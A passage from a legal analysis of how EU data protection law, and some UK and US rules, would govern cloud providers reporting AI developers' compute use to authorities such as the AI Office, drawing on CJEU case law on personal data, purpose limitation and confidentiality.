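The leading case on company names is *Volker und Markus Schecke* (C-92/09, 2010). EU rules required governments to publish the names of all farm subsidy recipients and the amounts they received. One recipient was a German farming partnership whose official title contained its partners' names. The CJEU held that a legal person can rely on the right to data protection only to the extent that its official title identifies one or more natural persons, as the partnership's did.

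The partnership won that point, but the court struck down the publication rules only for natural persons. It upheld the rules for legal persons, partly because legal persons already have to publish more about themselves, and partly because checking whether each company's name identifies an individual would unreasonably burden the authorities.

The judgment predates the GDPR and rests on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, so it is a little unclear how it fits with recital 14, which excludes company names without mentioning an exception. A careful provider would probably treat the name of a two-person firm named after its founders as personal data. It would not need to do the same for a developer with 500 employees that bears its founder's surname, since the firm's chip-hours reveal almost nothing about the founder.

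### IP addresses and login records

*Breyer* (C-582/14), decided in 2016, concerned information that doesn't identify anyone by itself. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected to federal government websites storing visitors' dynamic IP addresses, which change from one connection to the next. The website operators could not tell whose addresses they were, but the visitors' internet providers could.

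The CJEU held that the addresses were personal data for the website operator if it had legal means of getting the missing information from the internet company. German law appeared to offer such means, for example through the authorities after a cyberattack. The CJEU's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), case C-413/23 P, restates this rule and its limit, which is that a person is not identifiable if the law prohibits identifying them, or if doing so is impossible in practice because it would take disproportionate time, money and work.

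A cloud provider can usually identify the people in its access logs without help, because engineers tend to log in to individual accounts. The log is therefore personal data in the provider's hands. If an authority receives only IP addresses and times but has the power to ask the provider who logged in, *Breyer* suggests that the log is personal data for the authority as well.

Some lines in the log will not identify anyone. If 200 engineers reach the internet through one office connection, they share an IP address and are hard to tell apart without account names, while an engineer working from home has a separate address. Some logins come from automated software and relate to no particular person.

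### Would replacing names with codes help?

A provider could replace the names in a report with codes and keep the key to itself. The GDPR calls this pseudonymisation. The second of the two 2025 judgments, *SRB*, is about whether such data are still personal for the recipient.

The Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, asked the shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a failed Spanish bank, for comments on whether they should get compensation. It passed 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte, replacing each author's name with a random code that only the board could link to a person. Five complaints followed because the board's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte.

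The CJEU held that the comments were still personal data for the board, which had the key. They might not be personal data for Deloitte, but only if Deloitte could neither undo the coding nor identify who wrote them by other means, such as cross-checking with other information. The court rejected the argument that coded data are personal data for everyone as long as a key exists.

The board still lost on the main point. Its duty to tell people about Deloitte depended on whether the board could identify them when it collected their comments, not on whether Deloitte could identify them later. The court sent the case back to the lower court to decide a remaining argument.

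Suppose a cloud company sends an authority a login record with a code for each engineer. The record is still personal data for the cloud company. Whether it is for the authority depends mainly on the authority's powers, and a regulator is in a much worse position than Deloitte to claim that it can't identify anyone, since it can often demand the key. The claim would be more convincing if the law barred it from doing so. Even then, a code for "chief executive" hides very little when the report names the company. (Codes can still limit who sees the names inside an authority, which is a separate benefit.)

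The cloud company would also have to consider what to tell the engineers. Under the rules applied in *SRB*, an organisation must name the recipients of personal data, but a public authority that gets the data for "a particular inquiry" doesn't count as one. The GDPR has the same exception. It would probably cover a single request about one suspicious customer, but not a duty to file reports every quarter. If the engineers' employer supplied their names, a separate GDPR rule applies, with an exemption for some disclosures that the law expressly requires.

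The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, published its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* in July 2026. The guidelines accept that the same data may be anonymous for one body but not for another. The consultation on the draft ran until 30 October (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026).

A contractor working for the provider doesn't get this benefit. The digidata commentary *Anonymisation After SRB* reads the draft as applying the controller's point of view to its processors too. If a cloud company hires a firm to prepare its customer reports and gives it only coded logs, the firm should therefore still treat the logs as personal data.

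### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding its own version of this approach to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Under the proposed wording, quoted by the National Law Review, information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. It would not become personal data for that organisation just because a later recipient could identify the person.

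The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the watchdog for EU institutions, objected that this went further than *SRB*. They seem to be right about the later recipient, because in *SRB* the CJEU said that impersonal data can become personal when an organisation makes them available to someone who can identify the people concerned. The data are then "indirectly" personal for the organisation that passed them on.

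The difference could matter for customer reports. A data centre that rents space to a cloud company might record IP addresses without knowing whose they are, then report them to an authority that can find out. Under *SRB*, the data centre is probably handling personal data when it files the report, but under the Commission's wording it might not be.

EU member states have not accepted the new definition of personal data. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports that a draft circulated among them in February 2026 removed it. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that they agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), that position would keep the present definition and add an Article 25a on when pseudonymised data are personal, in line with *SRB*.

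The privacy group noyb claims that IP addresses and user IDs would regularly fall outside the GDPR under the new text, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. That is hard to reconcile with the other accounts of the text, though a lot may depend on how companies apply the new article. Even a narrower definition of personal data would probably change little for a cloud provider that knows which account each user ID belongs to.

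None of this is law yet, so the existing definition still applies. Negotiations can start only when the European Parliament adopts its own position, which it had not done as of 24 November 2026, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin.

### A sample report

The table classifies the fields of a report on a developer with several hundred employees, organised as a limited company.

| Field | Personal data? | What could change the answer |
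|---|---|---|
| Company name | No | The company is very small and its name identifies a person |
| Contact email | Yes, if it identifies an employee | The provider gives a shared address instead |
| Owner | Yes, if a person | The entry names only a parent company |
| Payment details | No, for a company bank account | The customer pays with a card in an employee's name |
| IP log | Yes, for most logins by people | The entry covers only automated software |
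| Chip-hours | No | The provider breaks them down by individual user |
| Region | No, for the data centre's location | The entry shows where an employee logged in from |
| Estimated FLOP | No | The customer is a sole trader |

The chip-hours describe the company's activity, and in a company of this size they have little connection with any one person. They don't become personal data just because they appear on the same page as the owner's name.

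A provider could therefore file a useful report with almost no personal data in it, giving only the company's name and registration number, a shared email address, the chip-hours, the region and the estimated FLOP. The IP log would be the easiest item to leave out. The report would be enough to alert an authority to an unfamiliar developer, but it would be much less useful against a shell company, because the authority would need to know who owned it.

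### The provider's two roles

The provider is normally the controller for account and billing data, so it doesn't need the customer's instructions to use those records. It still needs a legal basis for reporting any personal data in them, and its contract with the customer may restrict what it can disclose.

The provider is normally a processor for personal data that the customer stores or uses on the provider's machines. A developer's training data may include millions of web pages with people's names on them, and its servers may hold conversations between users and a chatbot. If a customer has only chess games and source code that contain no names, the processor rules don't apply to that material, but the contract still does.

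#### What a processor may disclose

Article 28 of the GDPR requires a contract under which the processor handles personal data only on the customer's documented instructions. The only exception is processing required by EU law or by member state law that applies to the processor. The processor must tell the customer about such a requirement before processing the data, unless that law forbids doing so on important grounds of public interest.

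Suppose the AI Office asks a cloud company for a customer's training logs, which contain the usernames of the customer's engineers. The AI Office can't compel the company to provide them, since its Article 91 power covers only developers. As a processor, the cloud company must refuse unless the customer instructs it to send the logs. It could send its own figure for the customer's chip-hours if the contract allows, because that figure isn't personal data.

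The exception applies if a court in a member state orders the company to hand over the same logs under a law that binds the company. The company can then comply without the customer's agreement, and would normally tell the customer first. The exception does not cover a demand based only on American law.

#### What happens if the provider decides to look

Suppose a cloud company suspects that a customer who declared its workload as inference is really training a large model. To find out, the company searches the customer's storage, including files that contain user conversations. The customer didn't ask for this search and no law required it. Article 28(10) of the GDPR treats a processor that decides for itself why and how to use personal data as a controller for that use.

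The company would then need its own legal basis for the search and would have obligations to everyone whose data it had searched, including chatbot users who may never have heard of it. It could also face larger fines. The maximum for breaking the GDPR's basic principles is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, compared with €10 million or 2% for breaching a processor's ordinary duties.

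Changing the contract might not solve this. A cloud company could add a clause in which every customer "instructs" it to scan for undeclared training, but its role depends on who really decides the purpose of the scanning. Scanning for malware to keep the customer's service secure fits the role of processor fairly well, but scanning to inform a regulator looks much more like the company's own purpose, or the government's.

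Measurements from outside the customer's software cause fewer problems. Electricity use doesn't identify anyone, but network traffic can. A cluster that runs a chatbot exchanges data with its users' IP addresses, which may be personal data after *Breyer*. The provider could reduce the risk by keeping only the volume of traffic and the number of addresses, which should be enough to recognise a busy chatbot.

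A reporting law could settle much of this in advance by making the provider the controller for a short list of measurements and ruling out searches of customers' files. EU or national law can designate the controller when it sets the purposes and means of the processing.

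## For what purposes may reported data be used?

An authority may use the personal data in a customer report for the purpose that the reporting law sets. It may use the data for another purpose only if that purpose is compatible with the original one or another law permits the change. The provider needs a legal basis before it can share the data with the authority.

### The provider's legal basis

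Article 6(1) of the GDPR lists six legal bases, and every use of personal data must fit at least one. A provider filing a compulsory report would rely on Article 6(1)(c), which covers processing necessary to comply with a legal obligation. Under Article 6(3), that obligation must come from EU law or the law of a member state that binds the provider.

EU law already contains duties of this kind. Vehicle makers, for example, must give independent repairers and parts dealers access to vehicle identification numbers, which can sometimes be traced to an owner. In *Gesamtverband Autoteile-Handel eV v Scania CV AB* (C-319/22), the CJEU treated this duty as a legal obligation under Article 6(1)(c). A European law on customer reports could presumably work the same way.

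An American statute would not qualify. Suppose Congress turned the January 2024 draft into law, and an American cloud company asked its Irish subsidiary for the names and IP addresses of a customer's engineers. The subsidiary could not rely on Article 6(1)(c), because no EU or Irish law would require the disclosure. (Sending the data abroad raises further problems, which a later section covers.)

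Two of the other bases, contract and consent, rarely fit. Article 6(1)(b) covers processing needed to perform a contract only if the person concerned is a party to it, and the provider's contract is with the engineer's employer. If the provider relied on consent, any of a customer's 200 engineers could refuse, and employees often can't refuse freely when their employer wants them to agree.

### Could a provider report voluntarily?

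No law now requires providers to report on their customers, so a provider that wanted to warn the AI Office about a customer would probably have to rely on "legitimate interests" under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR. That basis applies only if the provider or someone else has a legitimate interest, the disclosure is necessary for that interest, and the interests of the people whose data is disclosed do not override it.

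In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), the CJEU held in 2023 that a private company cannot, in principle, claim a legitimate interest in helping the police fight crime when this is unrelated to its business. Under recital 50 of the GDPR, however, a company can have a legitimate interest in telling an authority about possible crimes or threats to public security. The recital refers to individual cases and makes an exception where the company is under a binding duty of secrecy.

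A provider's justification for reporting seems strongest when the customer's conduct affects the provider itself. Suppose a customer signs a declaration that it will use 16,384 H100s only for inference, but the network traffic then looks like training. The provider has a business interest in enforcing its terms, and could probably justify a single report that names the person who signed the declaration. It would struggle to justify a monthly list of the engineers at every large customer, because it suspects almost none of them of wrongdoing.

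Under the GDPR, a person can also object when a provider relies on legitimate interests to disclose their data, and the provider must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. This right does not apply when the provider is complying with a legal obligation.

The easiest solution is to leave people out of a voluntary report, which then needs no legal basis under the GDPR.

### Writing the purpose into the law

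Under Article 5(1)(b), organisations may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". In *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), case C-77/21, the CJEU explained that an organisation must identify its purposes no later than when it collects the data and state them clearly. The purposes must also fit one of the legal bases in Article 6.

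A reporting law that let an authority use reports "for AI safety" would probably be too vague. Almost anything an AI regulator does could count as AI safety, from checking a notification to investigating an engineer who criticises his employer online. A better clause would let the authority use reports to find developers that have passed the Article 51 threshold without notifying the Commission, and to check the training compute that other developers declare.

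The law should also restrict later use of the reports. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the Data Retention Directive, which made telephone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications. One reason, according to the Court's *Protection of personal data* (2024), was that the directive contained no objective criterion limiting the authorities' use of the records to sufficiently serious crimes. Customer reports are much less intrusive, since they concern a few companies and their staff rather than the whole population. But the analogy suggests that the law should not let the authority decide for itself how else to use them.

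A provider could add "reporting to AI authorities" to its privacy notice, which might set the purpose for data it collects from then on. But the notice would not create a legal basis for reporting, and it would not change the purpose for which existing customers' records were collected.

### When is a new purpose compatible?

If neither consent nor a suitable law supports the new purpose, Article 6(4) gives five factors for deciding whether it is compatible with the original one. *Digi* shows how to apply them.

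Digi, a Hungarian internet and television company, had a server failure in April 2018. It copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database to find and correct errors, then forgot to delete the copy. Nearly 18 months later, an ethical hacker told the company he had got into its systems and could reach data on some 322,000 people. The Hungarian data protection authority fined Digi about €248,000.

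The CJEU held that making the copy was further processing, but that the GDPR allows further processing for a compatible purpose. It required a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the original and later purposes. Correcting errors had such a link with the subscription contracts, because the errors could disrupt the service customers had paid for. The CJEU left the final decision to the Hungarian court. Keeping the copy after the tests ended broke a separate rule on storage, even though the company said it had overlooked the copy.

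By analogy, a cloud company could probably copy some account records to test whether its billing software counts chip-hours correctly. The table compares Digi's copy with a less similar case, in which a cloud company voluntarily gives an AI authority details from its billing records.

| Factor | Digi's test database | Voluntary report from billing records |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Close, since errors could disrupt the service | Weak, since a provider can bill a customer without telling an authority |
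| Context and expectations | Subscribers expect the company to fix faults | Engineers probably don't expect a regulator to see their logins |
| Nature of the data | No sign of sensitive data | Mostly business details, but login records show when and where people work |
| Consequences | No sign that the copying itself harmed anyone | Possible investigation of the company, its directors or its owners |
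| Safeguards | No sign that they were missing | Codes can replace names, but the provider loses control once it sends the report |

The voluntary report does badly on the first two factors and not very well on the fourth. A provider would have a better argument if the customer had lied about how it was using the machines, because enforcing the contract is closer to the provider's original reason for collecting the data.

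### Exceptions made by law

A reporting law could avoid the compatibility test, because Article 6(4) does not require it where the new use is based on EU or member-state law that is necessary and proportionate for one of the objectives in Article 23(1). Those objectives include national security, defence, public security, fighting crime, important economic interests such as taxation, and related regulatory inspections.

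Article 23 lets legislators restrict people's rights, such as the right to know who receives their data, in pursuit of the same objectives. A law that does so must cover, where relevant, matters including the purposes, the kinds of data, the extent of the restriction, the safeguards against abuse, the controller and the storage period.

Lawyers disagree about which part of the GDPR lets member states permit the use of data for a new purpose, as Monika Mikiver and Nele Siitam describe in *Data-driven Public Administration and the GDPR* (2024). Some commentators point to Article 6(4), others to Article 6(2) and 6(3) or to a combination. In a 2022 tax case, the CJEU relied on Article 23 without explaining why it left out Article 6(4).

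The court did apply Article 6(4) a year later. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, Judgment of 2 March 2023, C-268/21, Norra Stockholm Bygg*, a party to a Swedish civil case wanted a staff register that a company had compiled for tax inspections. The court required the change of purpose to satisfy Article 6(3) and 6(4) and to be necessary and proportionate. By analogy, someone suing a developer could not get the engineers' login records merely because an authority already held a copy. A drafter can avoid most of the dispute by writing a law that satisfies both articles.

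### When an authority asks for customer data

The 2022 tax case *Valsts ieņēmumu dienests* (C-175/20) is probably the closest precedent for customer reports. Latvia's tax authority wanted to know who was selling cars through an online advertising site. According to Lexxion's *‘SS’ SIA v Valsts ieņēmumu dienests*, the authority asked the site's operator for the cars' serial numbers and the advertisers' telephone numbers from a past period. If the operator could not restore the authority's access to this information, it was to send it at the start of each month.

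Latvian law required advertising sites to give the tax authority, on request, information about taxpayers who had used them. One site's operator argued that the authority's demand broke the GDPR.

The CJEU held that the GDPR applied to the tax authority's request as well as to the operator's reply. The authority could not depart from the principles in Article 5(1) unless a law under Article 23 allowed it to. But the GDPR did not rule out the request, as long as the data were necessary for its specific purposes and the period they covered was no longer than strictly necessary. Horten's *EU judgment Tax authorities must comply with GDPR in connection with controls* adds that the authority may not collect personal data in a general and undifferentiated way.

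The Latvian demand resembles a customer reporting requirement in that a private company had to regularly send a public authority information about its customers, so that the authority could find out which of them had broken a rule. By analogy, the GDPR would not rule out monthly customer reports as such, but the authority would have to show why it needed each kind of personal data and why it needed the data monthly. The analogy is imperfect because many of the car sellers were presumably private individuals, whereas the customers of a frontier cluster are companies.

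The law firm Eubelius warns in *Information requested by the tax authorities* (2022) that a company risks breaking the GDPR if it hands over personal data without examining the request. A cloud company that receives a request for "all account data on AI customers" should therefore ask which law the authority is using and what it wants the data for.

#### How detailed must the law be?

The CJEU did not clearly decide whether the Latvian statute was precise enough. Mikiver and Siitam infer that a fairly general statute may be acceptable if the authority gives detailed reasons for each request, so that the statute and the reasons together make clear what it may collect and why. They also mention a 2023 judgment (T-451/20) in which the EU's General Court accepted the Commission's general power to request information from companies as a sufficient basis for a request that included personal data.

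That flexibility would help little with automatic reports. If a cloud company files every quarter, no official writes a reasoned request each time, so the statute would have to contain the detail.

Mikiver and Siitam think legislators should set detailed limits when an authority screens large amounts of data to pick out particular people. This could matter for training runs split between providers. If three unfamiliar companies each rent 5,000 chips from a different provider, their chip-hours look unremarkable, but the reports might name the same owner for all three. An authority could find the connection by comparing owners' names across thousands of reports. That is a good reason to collect the names, but the comparison is also screening, so the law should expressly permit it.

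### Passing reports from one authority to another

Romania's tax authority gave the national health insurance fund data on the incomes of self-employed people, and the fund then demanded unpaid contributions from them. Smaranda Bara and many others went to court, complaining that nobody had told them about the transfer. The CJEU decided *Smaranda Bara and Others v Președintele Casei Naționale de Asigurări de Sănătate* (2015), case C-201/14, under the directive that preceded the GDPR.

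The Romanian government pointed to a statute that required public bodies to send the fund the data it needed to establish whether someone was insured. But income data was not necessary for that, because people with no taxable income could also be insured. The two authorities had set out the details of the transfers in a protocol they never officially published.

The CJEU ruled that the authorities had to inform people of the transfer and of the later use of their data. A law could have restricted this duty, but the unpublished protocol was not a law.

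By analogy, an AI authority and a tax office could not rely on a private memorandum to exchange the names of developers' owners. Without a published law covering those names, they would have to tell the owners and have another legal basis for the exchange. The GDPR keeps a similar duty to inform people, except where a law expressly provides for obtaining or disclosing the data and protects the people concerned.

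### The Commission has its own regulation

The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, is subject to Regulation 2018/1725 rather than the GDPR. According to guidance from the Court of Justice of the European Union, this regulation has governed EU institutions' use of personal data since December 2018 and is meant to match the GDPR as closely as possible.

Regulation 2018/1725 contains the same purpose limitation principle and the same five compatibility factors. It does not include legitimate interests as a legal basis, so the AI Office would have to rely mainly on its public tasks or on a legal obligation, either of which must be grounded in EU law. Only EU law, not national law, can exempt the Commission from the compatibility test.

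When a national authority asks the Commission for personal data, Article 9 requires the authority to establish that it needs the data for a task or a specific purpose in the public interest. If the Commission sends the data on its own initiative, it must show that doing so is necessary and proportionate.

The European Data Protection Supervisor can fine an EU institution up to €50,000 for each breach of the basic principles, and up to €500,000 a year in total. These fines are much smaller than those under the GDPR, which can reach €20 million or more for a cloud company. But the Supervisor can also order an institution to stop using the data, which would probably worry the AI Office more than a fine.

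### One report and five further uses

Suppose a future EU law requires cloud companies to report large customers to the AI Office so that the Office can find developers that missed their AI Act notification. One report covers a developer that has submitted no notification. It lists 21 million H100-hours of compute, enough for about 3 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. It also names an individual who owns 30% of the company and the engineer who manages the account, and it includes the engineer's login records.

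The AI Office can compare the reported chip-hours with its list of notifications and ask the engineer for an explanation, because the law requires the report for that purpose. Five other groups of officials then want to use the report.

Commission statisticians want to publish the total compute that European developers rent. Both the GDPR and Regulation 2018/1725 treat statistical use of data as compatible with the original purpose if there are suitable safeguards. The statisticians don't need to know who owns each company or manages its account, so the AI Office should send them the chip-hours without the names.

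**Export control.** A national agency wants to know whether the owner of a large cluster is acting for a company under an arms embargo. This is somewhat related to the original purpose, since both involve finding out who is behind the cluster. But the owner could face a criminal investigation as a result, and nothing in the reporting law indicated this. The AI Office would probably need an EU law that permits the disclosure. Legislators who want to allow this use could include it in the reporting law from the start, on grounds of public security.

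**A competition case.** The Commission's competition department suspects that the cloud company gives one developer better terms than it gives that developer's rivals. Using the owner's or engineer's details in this case would be a new purpose, even though the department and the AI Office are both part of the Commission. The department probably doesn't need those details, because it is interested in prices and chip-hours. If it later needs employees' emails, it can request them from the companies under its own powers, as in Case T-451/20.

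**Tax.** A national tax office wants to check whether the owner declared his dividends. This closely resembles *Bara*, because one authority would pass data to another that wants to collect money from the person the data concerns. Without an EU law covering the transfer, the AI Office should probably refuse. The tax office can ask the developer directly under national law, and C-175/20 suggests the request could succeed if it is specific enough.

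Suppose the police suspect the engineer of stealing the model's weights one weekend and ask the AI Office for his logins from those two days. A theft investigation has little to do with AI Act notifications, but fighting crime is one of the objectives for which a law may permit a new use. A request about one suspect and two days is much more likely to be allowed than a request for every login record in the archive. The police could avoid the question of reuse by the AI Office by getting a court order for the cloud company's original logs.

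The AI Office would have to tell the owner or the engineer before using their data for a new purpose, unless an exception applied. In the criminal inquiry, a warning could lead the suspect to destroy evidence, so the law would need to let the authorities delay the warning.

### Purpose limitation does not protect company figures

The AI Office could share the figure of 21 million chip-hours with all five groups, or even publish it, without breaking the GDPR or Regulation 2018/1725, because the figure does not relate to an identifiable person.

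The developer would probably care more about this figure than about its engineer's login times. At $5 per chip-hour, it shows that the developer spent about $105 million. A rival could use it to estimate the new model's size, and an investor could guess when the developer will need more money.

Other laws have to protect company figures. For example, Article 28 of Regulation 1/2003 generally allows the Commission to use information from its competition inquiries only for the purpose for which it was acquired. A reporting law could include a similar rule for chip-hours and training dates, alongside the confidentiality rules covered in the next section. Otherwise, an AI authority could pass on the size of an unannounced model fairly freely, even though it would have to be careful with the account manager's name.

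### How much personal data is necessary?

Article 5(1)(c) requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. This principle, called data minimisation, applies both to the items legislators require and to what the provider chooses to send.

To find a missed notification, the AI Office needs the company's name, its chip-hours and a way to contact it. Login records do not help with that. The January 2024 draft included a request for them, so it would have been very hard to reconcile with this principle if it had been a European law.

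Owners' names are easier to justify, because they can reveal a shell company or a training run split between several firms. An authority that compares owners across reports may also need a way to distinguish people with the same name. A year of birth would often be enough, without the full date of birth and home address that Egan and Heim wanted providers to collect.

Administrative convenience is a weak argument for collecting more data. In a 2022 case about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests (C-184/20), the CJEU held that a shortage of staff to check the declarations could not justify publishing so much about the officials' private lives. By analogy, an AI authority could not demand every engineer's logins just because it had too few inspectors to ask individual providers for them later.

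A report can also contain too little data to be adequate for its purpose. If it gives only a code for the customer and no way to look it up, the AI Office can't compare it with the list of notifications. A law could deal with both problems by requiring reports in stages. The provider would first send the company's details and chip-hours, then name its owners if the authority did not recognise the company, and supply login records only in response to a reasoned request about a particular incident.

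### The United Kingdom

The UK has its own version of the GDPR, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes voluntary reporting and reuse easier than in the EU. The Act creates a list of "recognised" legitimate interests, for which a company does not have to weigh its reasons against the interests of the people concerned. The list includes protecting national security, preventing crime, and answering a public body that says it needs the data for a public task with a basis in law. If the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, made such a request, a British cloud company could tell it who manages a customer's account, but would have to limit its answer to what was necessary. If nobody had asked, the company would need another ground, such as national security. The Act also lists purposes that automatically count as compatible with the original one, including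 preventing crime and collecting tax. A British authority that wanted to give a tax office the account owner's name would therefore face fewer obstacles than the AI Office would.

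## Who may see the reports, and how long are they kept?

A customer report can harm the customer even if the authority uses it only for its proper purpose. For example, the cloud company's own AI team might see a rival's training plans. A reporting law therefore needs rules and technical measures that let only named bodies and staff see the reported information.

### Inside the provider

Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with some of the developers that rent their chips. A reporting duty could make their cloud staff collect facts much more sensitive than the size of an order, such as when a customer expects a training run to end or whether anyone has stolen its model weights.

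The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (January 2024) would have required providers to keep records away from employees "without a need-to-know", by encryption or other means. This seems to have covered copies of the AI reports as well as identity files. But the draft did not define a need to know, so a director in charge of both cloud services and AI research could have claimed to need the figures to plan new data centres. The draft also relaxed the limits when providers shared threat information with one another, which makes sense for stolen credit cards but would be risky for training plans.

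In Europe, Article 5(1)(f) of the GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data secure, and Article 32 requires security measures that match the risk, such as encryption. Article 25 requires them to design their systems so that, by default, they use and expose only the personal data each purpose needs. The GDPR does not cover company figures such as chip-hours, so the customer has to rely mainly on its contract and trade secret law to protect them. The Digital Markets Act bars large platforms from using business customers' non-public data to compete with those customers, but only for services that the European Commission has designated.

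A reporting law could fill the gap by setting out who sees what.

| Staff | What they need | What to keep from them |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | Customer's name and chip-hours | Training dates and security answers |
| Capacity planning | Chips in use at each site, and when they become free | Customers' names |
| Compliance | The whole report | Files that the customer stores on the machines |
| In-house AI developers, investment staff | Nothing about individual customers | The report and customer-level billing data |

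The provider has to restrict access to its billing database as well as to the reports, because anyone who can see a customer's chip-hours can estimate the FLOP. It should store the reports on a separate system that its ordinary administrators can't open, and make compliance staff wait, perhaps a year, before they move to the AI team. Someone in senior management will still oversee both the cloud and AI businesses. The compliance team could report to the board's audit committee instead, which would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it.

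### At the authority

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps apply the Act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, including chip-hours. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, must protect the data with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it once they no longer need it. A report that a cloud company volunteered to the AI Office would probably fall under Article 78, since the Office would use it to apply the Act. A separate reporting law should include a similar clause to remove any doubt.

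Outside experts may also see confidential material. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out procedural rules for investigating general-purpose models, requires experts who evaluate a model to follow Article 78 and keep suitable security protocols. They must also observe the EU treaties' rule on professional secrecy, which continues to bind people after they leave their posts. Before appointing an expert, the European Commission must consider the expert's contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. That is a fairly short period, because many of the best-qualified people in the field have worked for a leading developer.

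#### The American clause

The September 2024 draft relied on section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act (in the U.S. Code under *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*), which bars officials from publishing or disclosing information that the President deems confidential or that the company supplying it has asked to keep confidential. Anyone who wilfully breaks the rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. According to the Federal Register notice, BIS would have treated everything companies submitted as confidential. But the draft had companies email their quarterly notices, even though these would list unannounced training runs.

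Section 705(d) protects company figures as well as names, but the President can lift the protection by deciding that secrecy is contrary to the interest of national defence. The limits on sharing within the government are unclear. From 1953 to 1992, a paragraph on old price-control records restricted disclosure "to another Federal agency". Congress has since deleted that paragraph, and the remaining text does not mention other agencies. BIS carries out its industry surveys at the request of bodies such as the Defense Department, so it presumably expects to share some of the answers.

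Section 705 also expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* gave 30 September 2026 as the expiry date for most of the Defense Production Act, and its *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) does not list Section 705 among the permanent provisions. President Trump invoked the Act on 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*, so Congress has presumably extended at least part of it.

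If the Act lapsed, the government could still prosecute earlier leaks, but the text doesn't clearly cover someone leaking an old report after the lapse. Section 705 would let the President demand information for another two years, but the confidentiality clause has no matching extension. A lasting reporting duty would need a confidentiality rule that doesn't expire.

### Showing a developer the evidence

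Suppose the Commission accuses a developer of failing to notify it of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The evidence includes a cloud company's spreadsheet of chip-hours for twelve customers. The developer has a right to respond to the evidence, but it could learn a lot about its competitors from the other eleven customers' entries.

The European Commission's procedural rules deal with this by using outside advisers. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) describes the draft that the Commission published for comment in March, and the final version has been in force since 10 August 2026. Once the Commission has sent the developer its preliminary findings, the developer can request the documents they mention, with business secrets redacted. A limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the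 documents on the file without redactions.

In the example, an outside expert could check whether the cloud company had counted another customer's chip-hours as the developer's. The expert could not tell the developer what the other customers rented, or use the spreadsheet for anything except this investigation and related proceedings. An adviser who takes a job with the developer or a company in the same markets within three years of the investigation's end must tell the Commission. The advisers have a week to request a redacted version of a document that the developer hasn't seen.

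The Commission can withhold a document even from the advisers if the harm from disclosure would outweigh the developer's need for it in its defence. The Commission also does not disclose its internal documents.

A cloud company that volunteers records to the Commission accepts that others may see them under these rules. It can claim that parts are confidential, but if it doesn't justify the claim when asked, the Commission may treat those parts as not confidential. These protections cover information obtained for formal proceedings, so reports made earlier depend on Article 78 for protection.

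The Commission wants similar rules for some AI systems, as opposed to models. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes an October 2026 draft that covers systems built into very large online platforms and systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. Companies would again see the full file only through outside advisers. The consultation closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year.

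### Other agencies and the public

When the law lets an AI authority help another agency, the authority can often answer the agency's question without sending the report. An export agency might ask whether a named company rented more than 750 H100s in the past year. A yes or no would be enough to decide whether to investigate. If the agency does need the record, it should accept the same confidentiality rules and deletion date. Otherwise, it could keep its copy long after the original is deleted.

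The public has an interest in knowing how much computing power AI developers use, and the authority could publish totals. But it has to be careful with small groups. If a country has only two large customers and the authority publishes their combined chip-hours, each can subtract its own and learn the other's exact figure.

#### Why the EU closed its ownership registers

Publishing the names of developers' owners would be much harder to justify after *WM and Sovim v Luxembourg Business Registers* (C-37/20 and C-601/20). A 2018 amendment to EU money-laundering law had required member states to let anyone look up a company's beneficial owners. The public could see each owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence and stake in the company. One of the claimants said he often travelled to dangerous countries and feared kidnapping if people could look up what he owned.

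The CJEU struck down the requirement in November 2022. It accepted that fighting money laundering could justify even a serious interference with privacy. But open access let an unlimited number of people learn about someone's wealth and investments, then copy and spread the information. An earlier version of the law had required members of the public to show a legitimate interest. The Commission had defended dropping that condition partly because "legitimate interest" was hard to define, but the court held that this difficulty did not justify opening the data to everyone.

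The judgment left access in place for the authorities and for banks checking their customers. Journalists and campaign groups working against money laundering can also have a legitimate interest in access. By analogy, a law could require providers to send owners' names to an AI authority, but it could not easily put those names on a public website. The AI Office's access to the ownership registers is less certain, because authorities have this access for purposes such as fighting money laundering. If the Office needed to check the owners named in a report, the reporting law should give it the right to consult the registers.

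### Telling the customer and its staff

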